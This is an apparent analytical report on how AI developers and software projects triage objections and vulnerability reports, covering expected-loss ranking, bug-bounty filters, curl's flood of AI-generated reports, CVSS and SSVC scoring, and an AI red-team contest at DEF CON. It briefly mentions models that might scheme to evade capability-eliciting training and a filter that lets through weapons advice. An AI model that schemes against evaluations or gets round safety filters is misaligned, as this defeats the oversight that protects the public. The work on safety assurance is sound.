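| Test requests resemble the training examples | 0.3 | $200,000 | $4,000 | 15 | 5.0 |
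| Two-week trial was too short | 0.2 | $1,000,000 | $40,000 | 5 | 1.2 |
| A published figure contains a typing error | 0.9 | $500 | $200 | 2.25 | 180 |
| Filter misses harmful requests in Welsh | 0.1 | $5,000 | $800 | 0.63 | 5.3 |

The additive score ranks the typing error first by a wide margin because it is likely and easy to check. The Welsh objection ranks second, although investigating it would take more effort than the expected benefit justifies. The two objections that could do the most harm rank last.

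Under the full method, Barrett and colleagues would investigate the trial objection before scoring anything, because it challenges a reasoning step. This corrects an error that scoring alone would produce. But strictly prioritizing logical flaws has a drawback. A transcript in which the assistant explains a workable production route contradicts a claim but doesn't challenge a reasoning step, so the method, read literally, would address it only after every small gap in the logic. The expected-loss rule doesn't separate objections this way, and it would rank the transcript first because the loss is so large.

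The rule's ranking depends on whose losses the developer counts. A rude answer that spreads on social media costs the developer money, while most of the harm from a chemical weapon falls on other people. A developer that counts only its own losses will rank embarrassment too high and danger to the public too low. Readers cannot tell from the ranking alone which losses the developer counted, so it should publish how it defines them.

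### One answer for many objections

The Welsh objection fails the test on its own, since an investigation costs $800 and the expected loss is $500. Suppose that 39 other people report the same weakness in 39 other languages, with the same probability and loss. A team that judges the objections one by one will reject all 40. But a single investigation covering all the languages might cost $6,000, and the expected losses add up to $20,000. The ratio of expected loss to cost for the group is 3.3, which moves it from last place to third, ahead of the typing error.

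Forty messages about Welsh would still describe only one possible loss of $5,000. But if the senders tested the filter independently, their results could raise the probability of that loss. An increase from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the expected loss to $2,500 and make the investigation worthwhile. If the senders copied the complaint from one another, the probability should hardly change, although one written reply can still serve all 40 people.

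Barrett and colleagues' score treats doubts as independent, but they recognise that real doubts often are not. One test may provide evidence about two doubts, or fixing one problem may make another irrelevant. They suggest that the team might assess some doubts as a group, but leave the method for later work.

A list of common objections could help to group them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from ten papers into seven broad categories, including logical fallacies, operating conditions the developer didn't assume, and invalid evidence. The paper offers the list as a checklist for finding doubts and warns that the categories overlap. They are also too broad to serve as families for triage. "Invalid evidence" would include both the Welsh objection and the complaint about the length of the trial, and no single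 answer could deal with both. A more useful family consists of all the objections that the same test would settle.

### When nobody knows the probability

The expected-loss rule needs a probability for each objection. Barrett and colleagues tried to get probabilities from a language model by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts such as economists and policy analysts. Each copy gave an estimate, received a summary of the others' answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than the site's own forecasts did.

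Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight doubts concerning the cyberattack case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the doubt that models might scheme to get around the training that developers use to reveal their abilities. The answers changed little over ten runs, so the method is repeatable, but its accuracy is unknown because nobody had established which doubts were right. The estimates would also do little to rank the seven, because the highest is less than a fifth above the lowest, while the losses could differ by a factor of a thousand. The order would therefore depend almost entirely on loss and cost.

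The rule is harder to apply to rare catastrophes. Suppose that an objection describes a way for the chat assistant to cause $10 billion of damage, and that a proper investigation would cost $100,000. Under the rule, the team should investigate if the probability is above one in 100,000. The team only needs to know whether the probability is above that threshold, but sensible people's estimates might range from one in 1,000 to one in ten million. The expected loss would then be anywhere from $10 million to $1,000, and the ratio of expected loss to investigation cost anywhere from 100 to 0.01, which could put the objection at either end of the earlier table.

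Critics can also meet the rule's probability threshold by exaggerating the damage. Describing damage of $10 trillion lowers the threshold to one in 100 million, and few people would feel confident that any scenario is less likely than that. A developer that followed the rule mechanically would spend all its time on the most extreme scenarios.

One protection is to investigate in stages. A specialist could first spend a day, at a cost of $800, checking only whether the objection describes a mechanism that could work. Many objections would fail this check, and spending the $100,000 on those that passed would be easier to justify. The developer could also reserve a fixed share of its hours, say 32 of the team's 160 each week, for catastrophic objections whose probability nobody can estimate, and rank these by how specific and plausible the mechanism is. The developer would have to set that share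 by judgement because no formula can determine it, and as with the inconsistency budget, the limit means more if it is set in advance.

Accepting D1 as a residual doubt does not solve the problem either, because the developer would have to estimate the risk from new kinds of attack that its monitoring misses. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developer added the monitoring because nobody can foresee those attacks, so nobody can convincingly quantify what happens if it fails. They suggest that developers might instead argue that society could withstand such an attack, but they do not develop the idea. Until somebody does, a developer that follows Assurance 2.0 has to leave the claim unsupported or narrow it to the kinds of attack it can assess.

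### Filters at the door

Ranking still requires somebody to look at every message. A developer can reduce this work by making it harder or more expensive to send a bad objection. Most of the theory on this comes from software bug bounties.

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models the problem as a conflict of interest. A hacker spends some time looking for possible flaws and can spend more time checking whether they are real. The organisation pays for each valid report and bears the cost of processing every report. Without further rules, hackers in the model do no checking, because they earn the same bounty for a real flaw whether or not they have checked it and face no penalty for invalid reports.

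The researchers compare three remedies. Under an accuracy threshold, the organisation accepts reports only from hackers whose past reports were valid often enough. A rate limit caps the number of reports each hacker can send in a given period. Under the third policy, the organisation raises its bounties but deducts money for each invalid report.

In the numerical example, a valid report is worth ten times what it costs to process a report, and one in five possible flaws is real. When all hackers are good at checking, the accuracy threshold improves the organisation's result by up to 70%, the rate limit by 55% and the penalty by 69%. Adding a group that is worse at checking reduces the gains to 31%, 13% and 52%. The penalty's gain falls least because each hacker can decide how much checking is worthwhile, while a threshold pushes everybody towards the same standard. The rate limit is also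 easy to set badly, since it suppresses useful work if it is too strict and achieves nothing if it is too loose.

Stuart Schechter, who studied the economics of software testing, had earlier proposed making testers pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues say organisations do not do this because it would keep many hackers away. A refundable deposit is milder, but the sender still needs money up front.

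Every filter also turns away some people who are right.

| Filter | Who may send an objection | Valid reporters it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Anyone who pays, with a refund if the objection is valid | People with little money, and critics who expect no reward |
| Reputation | People whose earlier objections were valid often enough | Newcomers, and specialists who raise uncertain but serious doubts |
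| Rate limit | Anyone, up to a fixed number in each period | People who find many real flaws at once |
| Penalty | Anyone willing to pay if the objection is invalid | People who cannot check a suspicion from outside |

A penalty for invalid reports discourages hackers who are unsure whether a flaw is real. If the bounty is $1,000 and the penalty is $250, a report with a 10% chance of being valid earns an average of $100 in bounties and costs an average of $225 in penalties. The hacker will report only if the chance is above 20%. But if the flaw would cause a loss of $1 million, the same report is worth an average of $100,000 to the developer, far more than an investigation costs. The model of Laszka and colleagues cannot represent this kind of loss, because it gives every valid report the same average value.

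The penalty is meant to make the hacker check a suspicion before reporting it, which is often possible with a software flaw. But someone who suspects that an AI developer's test requests resemble its training data cannot check without seeing both, so the penalty would punish the critic for the developer's secrecy. Critics who publish essays or open letters also usually get no bounty for being right, so any deposit or penalty gives them a reason to stay silent unless they are certain.

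The model assumes that the organisation judges reports honestly, even though it keeps the penalties for invalid ones. Each penalty offsets the cost of processing the report, and the organisation makes a profit if the penalty exceeds that cost. An AI company that judges objections to its own safety case already has a reason to reject them, and it should not also earn money by doing so.

Losing a few reporters matters more because people notice different flaws. Laszka and colleagues describe an experiment in which 30 people reviewed the code of a small web application with seven vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together find them all about 95% of the time. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. One participant thought it helped that the reviewers, unlike the developers,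 were not strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

Laszka and colleagues based their results on chosen numbers, not observations. Bounty platforms have introduced thresholds and rate limits, and HackerOne reported that its measures cut the share of invalid reports from 54% to about 25%, but that figure does not count valid reports that people never sent. A filter is safer when used to set how much attention a message gets. A newcomer's objection could get the ten-minute first look, so that a valid one has at least some chance of being recognized, while an objection from a critic with a good record goes straight to a specialist.

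### Keeping a record of dismissed doubts

The estimates behind a ranking can go out of date. An objection may be harmless for one version of a system and serious for the next, and the person who dismissed it may have left the company. In June 2026, Gohar and colleagues proposed Defeater Cards, a standard form for recording such decisions. Its 16 criteria cover where the objection came from, who raised it, which version and component it concerns, how severe it is and how the team dealt with it.

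The team records on the card why it dismissed a doubt, the assumptions behind the doubt, and the events that should make the team look at it again. Suppose the developer dismisses the Welsh objection because the assistant is offered only in English-speaking countries and the expected loss is small. The card would record the assumption about where the assistant is offered and name a launch in Wales as the trigger for a new assessment. Without the card, the team might forget the objection when planning the launch. The team can also send the recorded reason to the next person who complains about Welsh instead of assessing the objection again.

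If each card records the original estimates, the developer can check its ranking after a year by seeing whether about 10% of the objections it gave a 10% chance of being valid were valid. This check only covers objections that somebody investigated, which is another reason to investigate a random sample of those the developer dismissed.

Safety engineers disagree about who should see the record of past doubts about a safety case. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague who says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", which suggests that evaluators should judge the finished argument by itself. Others want to know which doubts the developers considered and how they resolved them. The software for Assurance 2.0 lets users show or hide old doubts. For AI safety cases, there is a strong argument for showing them, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether an objection was considered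 and dismissed or never read.

Gohar and colleagues demonstrated the cards in two case studies but left user studies for later, so nobody yet knows how well the cards work in a busy team. Filling in every field for 90 objections a week could take more time than the cards save. A team could fill in the full card only for doubts it investigates, and record just the reason, the assumptions and the trigger for the rest.

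### Programs that write objections

Developers can also use language models to look for objections with little effort before outsiders send them. *CoDefeater* tested this with GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models of 2026. The researchers gave it one claim at a time from two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and the other for the battery of a small drone. They then compared its output with 123 doubts that human analysts had written.

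The model fully matched more than half of the human doubts and partly matched more than a third. It missed fewer than 15%, mostly doubts about unstated assumptions. For example, a claim about the collider relied on monitoring a certain signal. The human analysts asked whether it was the right signal to monitor, a doubt missing from the model's output. The model also produced five reasonable doubts about the drone that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging birds, which do attack drones.

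The model's output also included repetitions and far-fetched suggestions, such as doubts about budget constraints. The study measured how many of the human doubts the model could find, but for triage a developer also needs to know what share of the output is worth investigating. If a developer attaches 500 generated doubts to an Assurance 2.0 case, it can't release the system until somebody has dealt with each one.

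Researchers have therefore tried to automate the review of safety cases and doubts, as well as the writing of them. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) has language models review the cases. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) proposes a program that scores machine-written doubts for quality, and tries it on the collider case and on a case for a car's adaptive cruise control. The program was built because two safety experts who had rated such doubts by hand showed little agreement about which were good.

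That disagreement is a problem for every formula that relies on expert estimates. The two reviewers in *CoDefeater* agreed closely, but they had the easier task of deciding whether a machine-written doubt matched a human one. Judging whether a doubt is worth pursuing is closer to what a triage team does. A scoring program can apply one standard consistently, but if experts disagree about the standard, there are no agreed answers to test the program against. Before relying on any ranking, a developer could ask two reviewers to score the same 50 objections separately. If their top tens have little in common, the order depends mainly on who did the scoring.

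## Records from software bug bounties and security queues

Strangers have sent software makers reports of security flaws for decades, and a few recipients publish how many they receive and how many are correct. These reports are easier to judge than most objections to a safety case, because somebody can usually run the program and see whether it fails. An AI developer should therefore be wary of copying a sorting method that fails even on these reports.

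### How curl's reports changed

curl is a free program for moving data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and servers contain it, and its maintainers put the number of installations at around thirty billion. In April 2019, the project began paying outsiders for valid security reports through the bounty platform HackerOne. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, has written about the results so often that the posts form a rough time series.

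*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025 curl's bug bounty had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. But only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, down from about 15% in 2024. Another 20% were "AI slop", reports people had produced with a language model about flaws that did not exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows one that named a function curl does not contain and included an invented record of a crash.

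Three or four of the security team's seven members each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. One report in 20 described a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each one it confirmed. At the $100 an hour used in the earlier examples, that is at least $3,000, so checking the reports cost more than the rewards.

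The curl project stopped paying for bug reports on January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called this an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code, but GitHub's reporting tools did not suit the team. On March 1, it returned to HackerOne but did not resume payments, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *curl security moves again*.

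Far fewer reports arrived in February, but from March they came faster than ever, and most were sound. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities. Many of the others described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. By May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he was spending almost every working day on them.

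Better reports increased the workload. A maintainer can often close a report about a nonexistent function quickly, but Stenberg wrote in his October slides that assessing a report takes "hours to days" and that better reports take longer. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July so its members could rest. Nobody reported an emergency, although Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, admitted that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. The team expected an avalanche of reports when it reopened on August 3, but it received seven in the first week and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of August 8, 2026.

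The queue soon filled again. curl's September 2, 2026 release came with ten published vulnerabilities, and in a letter of September 5 Stenberg mentioned an "extensive queue" still to assess. On September 15, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new code scanner reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer, under conditions that the curl team thought extremely hard to meet. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it HIGH, the second of its four severity levels, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

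Stenberg wrote in a letter of October 24, 2026, that about ten new reports were arriving each day. Even at the shortest handling time from 2025, 70 reports a week would take 105 hours.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15% | Yes |
| January to early July 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | Yes |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | No |
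| July 2026 | Closed | None | No |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 | No |
| September 2 to October 14, 2026 | Not published | 22 fixed in one release | No |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day | 13 awaiting release | No |

The team recognised the year's most serious report, on the HIGH flaw, within hours despite a long queue. This is encouraging, but the report came with a complete working demonstration, so one success is weak evidence of how the team handles serious reports that look unremarkable.

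### Whether ending payment improved the reports

The share of curl's reports that were confirmed roughly tripled after its bounty ended. Payment may have attracted invalid reports, and some evidence supports that explanation. Google was still paying for reports about its open-source software in September 2026, and when it stopped, it said that the vast majority of the automated submissions were invalid. Curl's unpaid reports from the same months were mostly sound.

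However, the AI tools improved over the same period. In October 2025, the curl team finished checking 809 possible problems that the AI tools ZeroPath and Aisle had listed. About 15% were real, and the team fixed them, according to Stenberg's letter of October 17, 2025. Skilled people with good tools were therefore producing useful findings before the bounty payments stopped. By the spring of 2026, almost everyone who wrote to curl was using AI.

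Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same change. curl's decision about its own bounty cannot explain the change at those projects. curl also changed reporting platforms twice within about a month, which could have discouraged some senders but not others. A better test would compare projects that had stopped paying bounties with similar projects that had not, over the same months.

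The record is clearer about the number of reports. The drop in February did not last, and by October the unpaid channel was receiving several times as many reports as the paid one ever had. An AI developer should not expect few objections just because it offers no reward.

### Reports that are right but change little

On November 5, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The project had asked for the scan, and its maintainers assessed the whole batch within two weeks. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the result:

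| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, severity LOW | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

Following the recommendation in the last finding would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Otherwise, the scanner was good at finding mistakes but poor at judging whether they mattered. It correctly reported a mistake in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a vulnerability in only 11%. Anyone who reports the share of objections that were "valid" therefore has to say whether they mean objections that identified any mistake or only those that identified a mistake that mattered.

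Plain bugs made up 80% of this batch, up from about 43% of reports earlier in 2026. Part of the increase comes from the team having begun to demand more before calling something a LOW vulnerability. Even so, Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, as many as the bounty had produced in more than six years.

This pattern probably applies to AI safety claims too. As critics get better tools, fewer of their objections will rest on invented facts, and more will be correct but immaterial. The developer will then have to explain why a real gap doesn't change the conclusion, which takes longer than dismissing a baseless objection and requires someone who understands the whole argument.

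The sender's own severity rating is not much help. Stenberg says that researchers almost never understate a flaw, and that over the last few years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below HIGH. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a policy based on this. Since October 26, people have had to report LOW and MEDIUM problems on curl's public issue tracker, and only HIGH and CRITICAL ones stay private until the team has released a fix.

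The policy lets volunteers share the work of handling reports by checking claims, proposing fixes and looking for related mistakes, although each report still takes as much work. It also lets attackers read about a flaw before users have the repaired version, so the team limits it to less serious problems. An AI developer could make the same division by publishing complaints about its statistics at once and keeping a working method for extracting weapons advice private until it has a fix.

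Publishing the reports also lets outsiders correct the team. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026), the project invited anyone to comment on a report before the team decides and to dispute the decision afterwards. The team will reassess if the objector gives a "reasonable and convincing argument". Each public report carries a label saying whether the team is still assessing it, has found no vulnerability, or has confirmed one at LOW or MEDIUM.

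In an earlier case, a written reason saved the curl team work. In December 2025, the team fixed a bug in how curl checked the names on security certificates. It decided that an attacker could exploit the bug only under a string of very unlikely conditions, so it did not give the bug an entry in CVE, the international catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The person who reported the bug appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes. MITRE asked the team for its reasons three times, and each time the team sent much the same reply with a link to the original public discussion. MITRE agreed with the team on June 24, 2026, 134 days after the appeal.

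This was the first such dispute since curl began assigning its own CVE numbers, and one case cannot show how often the team wrongly rejects reports. But the team did consider dismissing every LOW report without assessment, and decided against it because another body in the CVE programme could overrule the team on appeal. When an AI developer rejects a critic's objection, the critic usually has no comparable body to appeal to.

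The project also explains many of its rejections in advance. The curl disclosure policy lists 19 kinds of problem that the team does not normally treat as vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks and flaws in test code. A maintainer can then dismiss a report, with a reason, in one line. An AI developer could publish a similar list for its safety case, but it would have an incentive to make the list too long. Several of curl's exclusions allow exceptions, so a large memory leak, for example, may still count. The team also promises to have a human acknowledge every report, to explain every rejection, and to publish every report it has handled.

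### Microsoft, Google and Apple

Microsoft's security staff now receive about 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Casey Ellis, who helped build the bounty platform Bugcrowd, relays this figure from a talk by Joe Miller. The share of reports in which Microsoft found nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem does not exist.

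On these numbers, disproving baseless reports would take at least 2,400 hours a month (10,000 × 0.24 × 1 hour), or 15 engineers working 160 hours each. Before the increase, Microsoft would have received about 1,000 reports a month, which would have taken 1,000 hours to disprove at an hour each even if all of them were baseless. The work caused by baseless reports can therefore increase even when their share falls by almost half.

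Finding possible flaws costs far less than checking them. In the October slides, Stenberg quotes a calculation by Contrast Security for an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent 30 minutes on a first look at each finding, the review would cost about $128,000, some 400 times as much as the scan, not including fixes.

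Google responded on October 1, 2026, by closing its open-source bounty to reports of product vulnerabilities. The bounty covers Google's open-source software, including the programming language Go. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The freeze is narrower than that headline suggests, because Google still handles reports it received before October and accepts some flaws through other programmes. It also points researchers to a scheme that pays for improvements to the code, so someone who has found a flaw can still earn money by helping to repair it.

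Apple limited how many reports each researcher could have open at once. The Italian security company Bynario used a ChatGPT model to find more than 50 possible macOS flaws within three weeks, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. One flaw could reportedly give an attacker full control of a Mac, and might have sold for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. When Bynario tried to report it, Apple's system rejected the report because Bynario had reached its limit.

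Apple's system never let the report in, so no reviewer there overlooked the flaw, although it is sometimes described as lost in the noise. As the models of deposits and reputation predicted, rate limits shut out people who find many real flaws at once. Apple could have kept its limit and still received the report if the system had let Bynario withdraw a minor one to make room.

### Public schemes for ranking flaws

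Organisations that use software must also rank repairs, because they cannot install them all immediately. Several public schemes help them choose, each using a different criterion. The curl flaw CVE-2025-13034 shows how these schemes work.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures how severe a flaw is on a scale from 0 to 10. The public vulnerability database GCVE records the answers behind this flaw's score. An attacker can reach it over a network, needs no account and does not need the user to do anything, but the attack is complex. It could seriously compromise the integrity of data, but it would not expose secrets or shut anything down. Version 3.1 of CVSS turns each answer into a number and combines them:

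exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 (network) × 0.44 (complex) × 0.85 (no account) × 0.85 (no user action) = 2.22

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 (serious loss of integrity) = 3.60

The sum is 5.82, which CVSS rounds up to 5.9, a medium score. If the assessor had judged the attack to be simple, 0.77 would replace 0.44 and the score would be 7.5, which is high. One debatable answer can therefore change a flaw's severity category. The curl project refuses to publish CVSS scores because it thinks they often give the wrong severity. It also says in its policy that choosing between four levels is already hard enough.

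CVSS adds its scores for impact and ease of exploitation, just as the formula Barrett and colleagues proposed for scoring doubts adds its two parts. But CVSS sets the total to zero if the impact is zero, so a harmless flaw cannot outrank a dangerous one just because it is easy to exploit.

Attackers may never try to exploit a severe flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model trained on records of past attacks to estimate the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A score of 0.002 for the curl flaw would mean that attackers are likely to try to exploit about two in every 1,000 flaws with that score in that period. EPSS scores roughly correspond to the probability in the expected-loss rule, and CVSS scores to the loss, but neither measures the resources needed to investigate.

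CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A flaw qualifies only if there is reliable evidence of an attack and a clear remedy. CISA found no sign of exploitation when it assessed the curl flaw in January 2026, so the flaw did not qualify then. The list contains few false alarms, but flaws appear on it too late to protect the first victims.

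Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. CISA's version asks four questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so? For CVE-2025-13034, CISA answered no.
2. Could an attacker automate the attack against many targets? No.
3. Would a successful attacker gain total or only partial control? Partial.
4. How much would an attack harm the organisation's essential work and the public? Each organisation answers this for itself.

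With these first three answers, the tree leads to "Track" whatever the fourth answer is. "Track" means installing the repair with the next routine update. According to GCVE (2026), CISA judged that attackers could automate an attack on another curl flaw, CVE-2026-9545. While nobody is exploiting such a flaw, most organisations can still wait for the routine update, but an organisation in which an attack would do great harm reaches "Attend" and should repair it sooner.

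This tree is the easiest of the four schemes to adapt to objections. EPSS depends on a large record of past attacks, and nobody has a comparable record of which objections to AI safety claims proved right. A developer could still ask whether anyone has demonstrated the failure, whether an attacker could easily repeat it, how much of the safety case depends on the disputed claim, and how much harm would follow. If two reviewers disagree, they can see which answer they disagree about, whereas scores such as 5.9 and 7.5 may not show them why they disagree.

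NIST, the US standards agency, runs a national database that adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries, and in early 2024 it fell far behind on this work. In April 2026, it stopped trying to analyse every new entry. It now gives priority to flaws on CISA's list, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that the government classes as critical. The others stay in the database with no analysis scheduled.

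A vulnerability entry without a NIST score may describe a trivial flaw or a serious one that nobody at NIST has examined. Because NIST has published its priorities, users know not to treat a missing score as a sign that the flaw is minor. An AI developer that cannot read every objection could likewise publish which kinds it examines first and how many it has not examined.

### The dispute over gating

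Security specialists disagree about whether an overloaded team should restrict who may send reports. Ellis accepts limits as a temporary measure but thinks they are the wrong long-term answer, writing that "If someone finds a vulnerability, they've found a vulnerability." The flaw is just as dangerous to users whatever the finder's reputation. A team loses an hour if it wrongly treats a bad report as plausible, but if it rejects a good one, the flaw stays in place, the researcher learns not to bother next time, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it to anyone.

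The expected-loss rule supports this for serious flaws. If an hour of an engineer's time costs $100 and missing a flaw like the one in macOS would cost at least $100,000, a one-hour look is worthwhile even if only one in 1,000 such reports is real. But Apple, like the imaginary team of four, has limited hours, and spending one on every plausible report may leave none for fixing the flaws it confirms.

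Ellis recognises this problem. At Bugcrowd and elsewhere, skilled people reviewed every plausible report, on the principle that a real vulnerability must never be missed. That worked while plausible but wrong reports were rare. Ellis still defends the principle, but thinks that the work between receiving a report and fixing the flaw has to change, and that researchers need education and better tools for checking their findings before submitting them.

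People who run small projects have a stronger case for gates. curl's maintainers were exhausted by June, and closing to reports for July let them rest and return to neglected work. If a team's members resign, they will not assess any reports. The closure also treated all outside reporters alike, except customers with paid support contracts, who kept their access. A reputation threshold would have favoured established reporters.

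The closure had a downside that nobody can measure yet. If the researcher who found September's HIGH flaw had found it on July 1, the team would not have accepted the report until August 3, and attackers with similar tools might have found the flaw in the meantime. Several people often find the same flaw because they run the same tools on the same code. When a report is blocked, this makes it more likely that someone else will report the flaw to the team, but also that an attacker already knows about it.

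Some gates do little to stop invalid reports. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send them, but Stenberg found that this did not deter newcomers, who could open another account. A refundable fee might have slowed them down, but it seemed hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it. Stenberg does not reject all gates. The project would like to be able to limit how many reports a person can send and require a minimum account age, and it now allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes.

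A project also cannot solve the problem by refusing all reports that involve AI. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, so a ban would have excluded the genuine vulnerabilities along with the bad reports.

curl's experience supports using filters to set how much attention a report gets, because a quick look was enough to place most submissions below HIGH. A developer that still has to close its inbox should keep one route open for reports of severe harm that come with a demonstration. That exception would have let in both the macOS flaw, if Bynario had a working attack, and a transcript of the chat assistant explaining how to make a weapon.

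### What objections to safety arguments lack

A good report of a software flaw includes a reproducer, a small program or script that makes the flaw appear. In a guide for people who send reports, Stenberg explains that a reproducer helps prove the problem is real and that developers can turn it into a permanent test. Ideally the sender also supplies a patch, a proposed change to the code. Even a patch that is only 80% right saves the developers time and helps them understand the problem. AI has made reproducers much easier to create, but reports to curl still rarely include a finished patch.

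Most objections to a safety case have neither. The invented chat assistant shows what a critic could offer instead.

| Feature of a software report | If the filter let a request through | If the laboratory trial was too short |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducer | The exact request, and how often it works | None, because there is nothing to run |
| Affected version | The model and date | The claim and the edition of the safety case |
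| Patch | New examples for training the filter | A narrower claim, or a plan for a longer trial |
| Check that the repair works | Send the request again | Run the longer trial |

The transcript in the middle column is closest to a software flaw, but a language model may answer the same request differently each time. A single transcript is therefore weaker evidence than a crash that happens on every run, and the developer may need to repeat the request many times. Bounties for model behaviour deal mainly with problems of this kind, so they are a better guide to claims about filters than to claims about evidence.

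The curl project confirmed its worst flaw within hours, but the developer cannot settle the objection in the right-hand column that quickly. Specialists may still disagree about the answer after a longer trial. The queue figures for software therefore probably understate how long this kind of objection takes to assess.

Critics can still make such objections easier to assess. Stenberg asks people to begin with a few sentences in their own words explaining the problem and the harm it could cause, because anyone who cannot write them does not yet understand the flaw. A critic of the trial could name the claim the trial supports, explain why two weeks is too short, and say what result from a longer trial would settle the matter. The developer could then run the longer trial or explain why it would be uninformative.

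A developer should not require a reproducer before reading an objection. curl's code is public, so anyone can build the program and demonstrate a flaw, but a critic of the filter's test requests has no access to the data. In that case the developer should compare the requests with the training examples itself, or give both to a reviewer.

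## Red-team reports and bounties for AI models

A language model's answers vary, so one bad answer does not prove that the system has a flaw. AI developers that pay for reports about their models therefore have to decide what counts as a valid report. There is a detailed record of how one group worked this out during a contest at a 2024 hacking conference, where the rules changed twice on the first day.

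### Why a report about a model is harder to judge

Suppose a bounty pays for attacks that work at least half the time, and a reviewer tries each one ten times. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail this check about once in six. One that works 40% of the time would pass it more than a third of the time. With 100 tries, each error would happen less than 3% of the time, but somebody has to read 100 answers and decide which were harmful.

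That decision can depend on who is asking. A nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about a drug, and a refusal that stops the poisoner also fails the nurse. Laws and customs also differ, so a picture of a religious figure may be illegal in one country and popular in another.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) illustrates a further difficulty with two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and people already knew that language models invent things. The harm may have been the expected result of a known failure rate, or a sign of a deeper problem that the developer should have disclosed. To decide which, a reviewer has to know what the developer had said the model was for. If the developer had recommended it for legal research, the invented cases contradict that claim, but if the developer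 had warned against legal use, the lawyers ignored the warning.

A systematic flaw is a repeatable failure, rather than a single bad output, that contradicts what the developer says about the system. By this definition, a system has very few flaws if its developer promises very little about it. A safety case limits this problem because its author has to state testable claims.

### The OLMo contest at DEF CON

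In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI offered its Open Language Model, OLMo, as a target at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. The organisers deliberately wrote documentation with claims the model could not meet and challenged the audience to find where it fell short. Over two days, 495 people took part and produced 200 reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

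A report had to be significant, be supported by evidence, and show a conflict with the model's documentation, a criterion the rubric called consistency. The organisers gave little other guidance because they hoped for ideas they had not thought of.

A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation, judged the reports. McGregor and colleagues, who include members of the panel, compare each judgement to a small peer review. To save time, the panel began with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed them. The panel returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant. The most common fault was giving an example of a known kind of failure without showing that the failure was systematic. The panel sent standard replies for early rejections and more specific ones later in the process.

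A returned report could still be accepted. Volunteers argued the participants' side to the panel and helped participants improve their submissions. The contest software recorded every request and answer, so nobody could show the panel only the failures. Spot checks of these records found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

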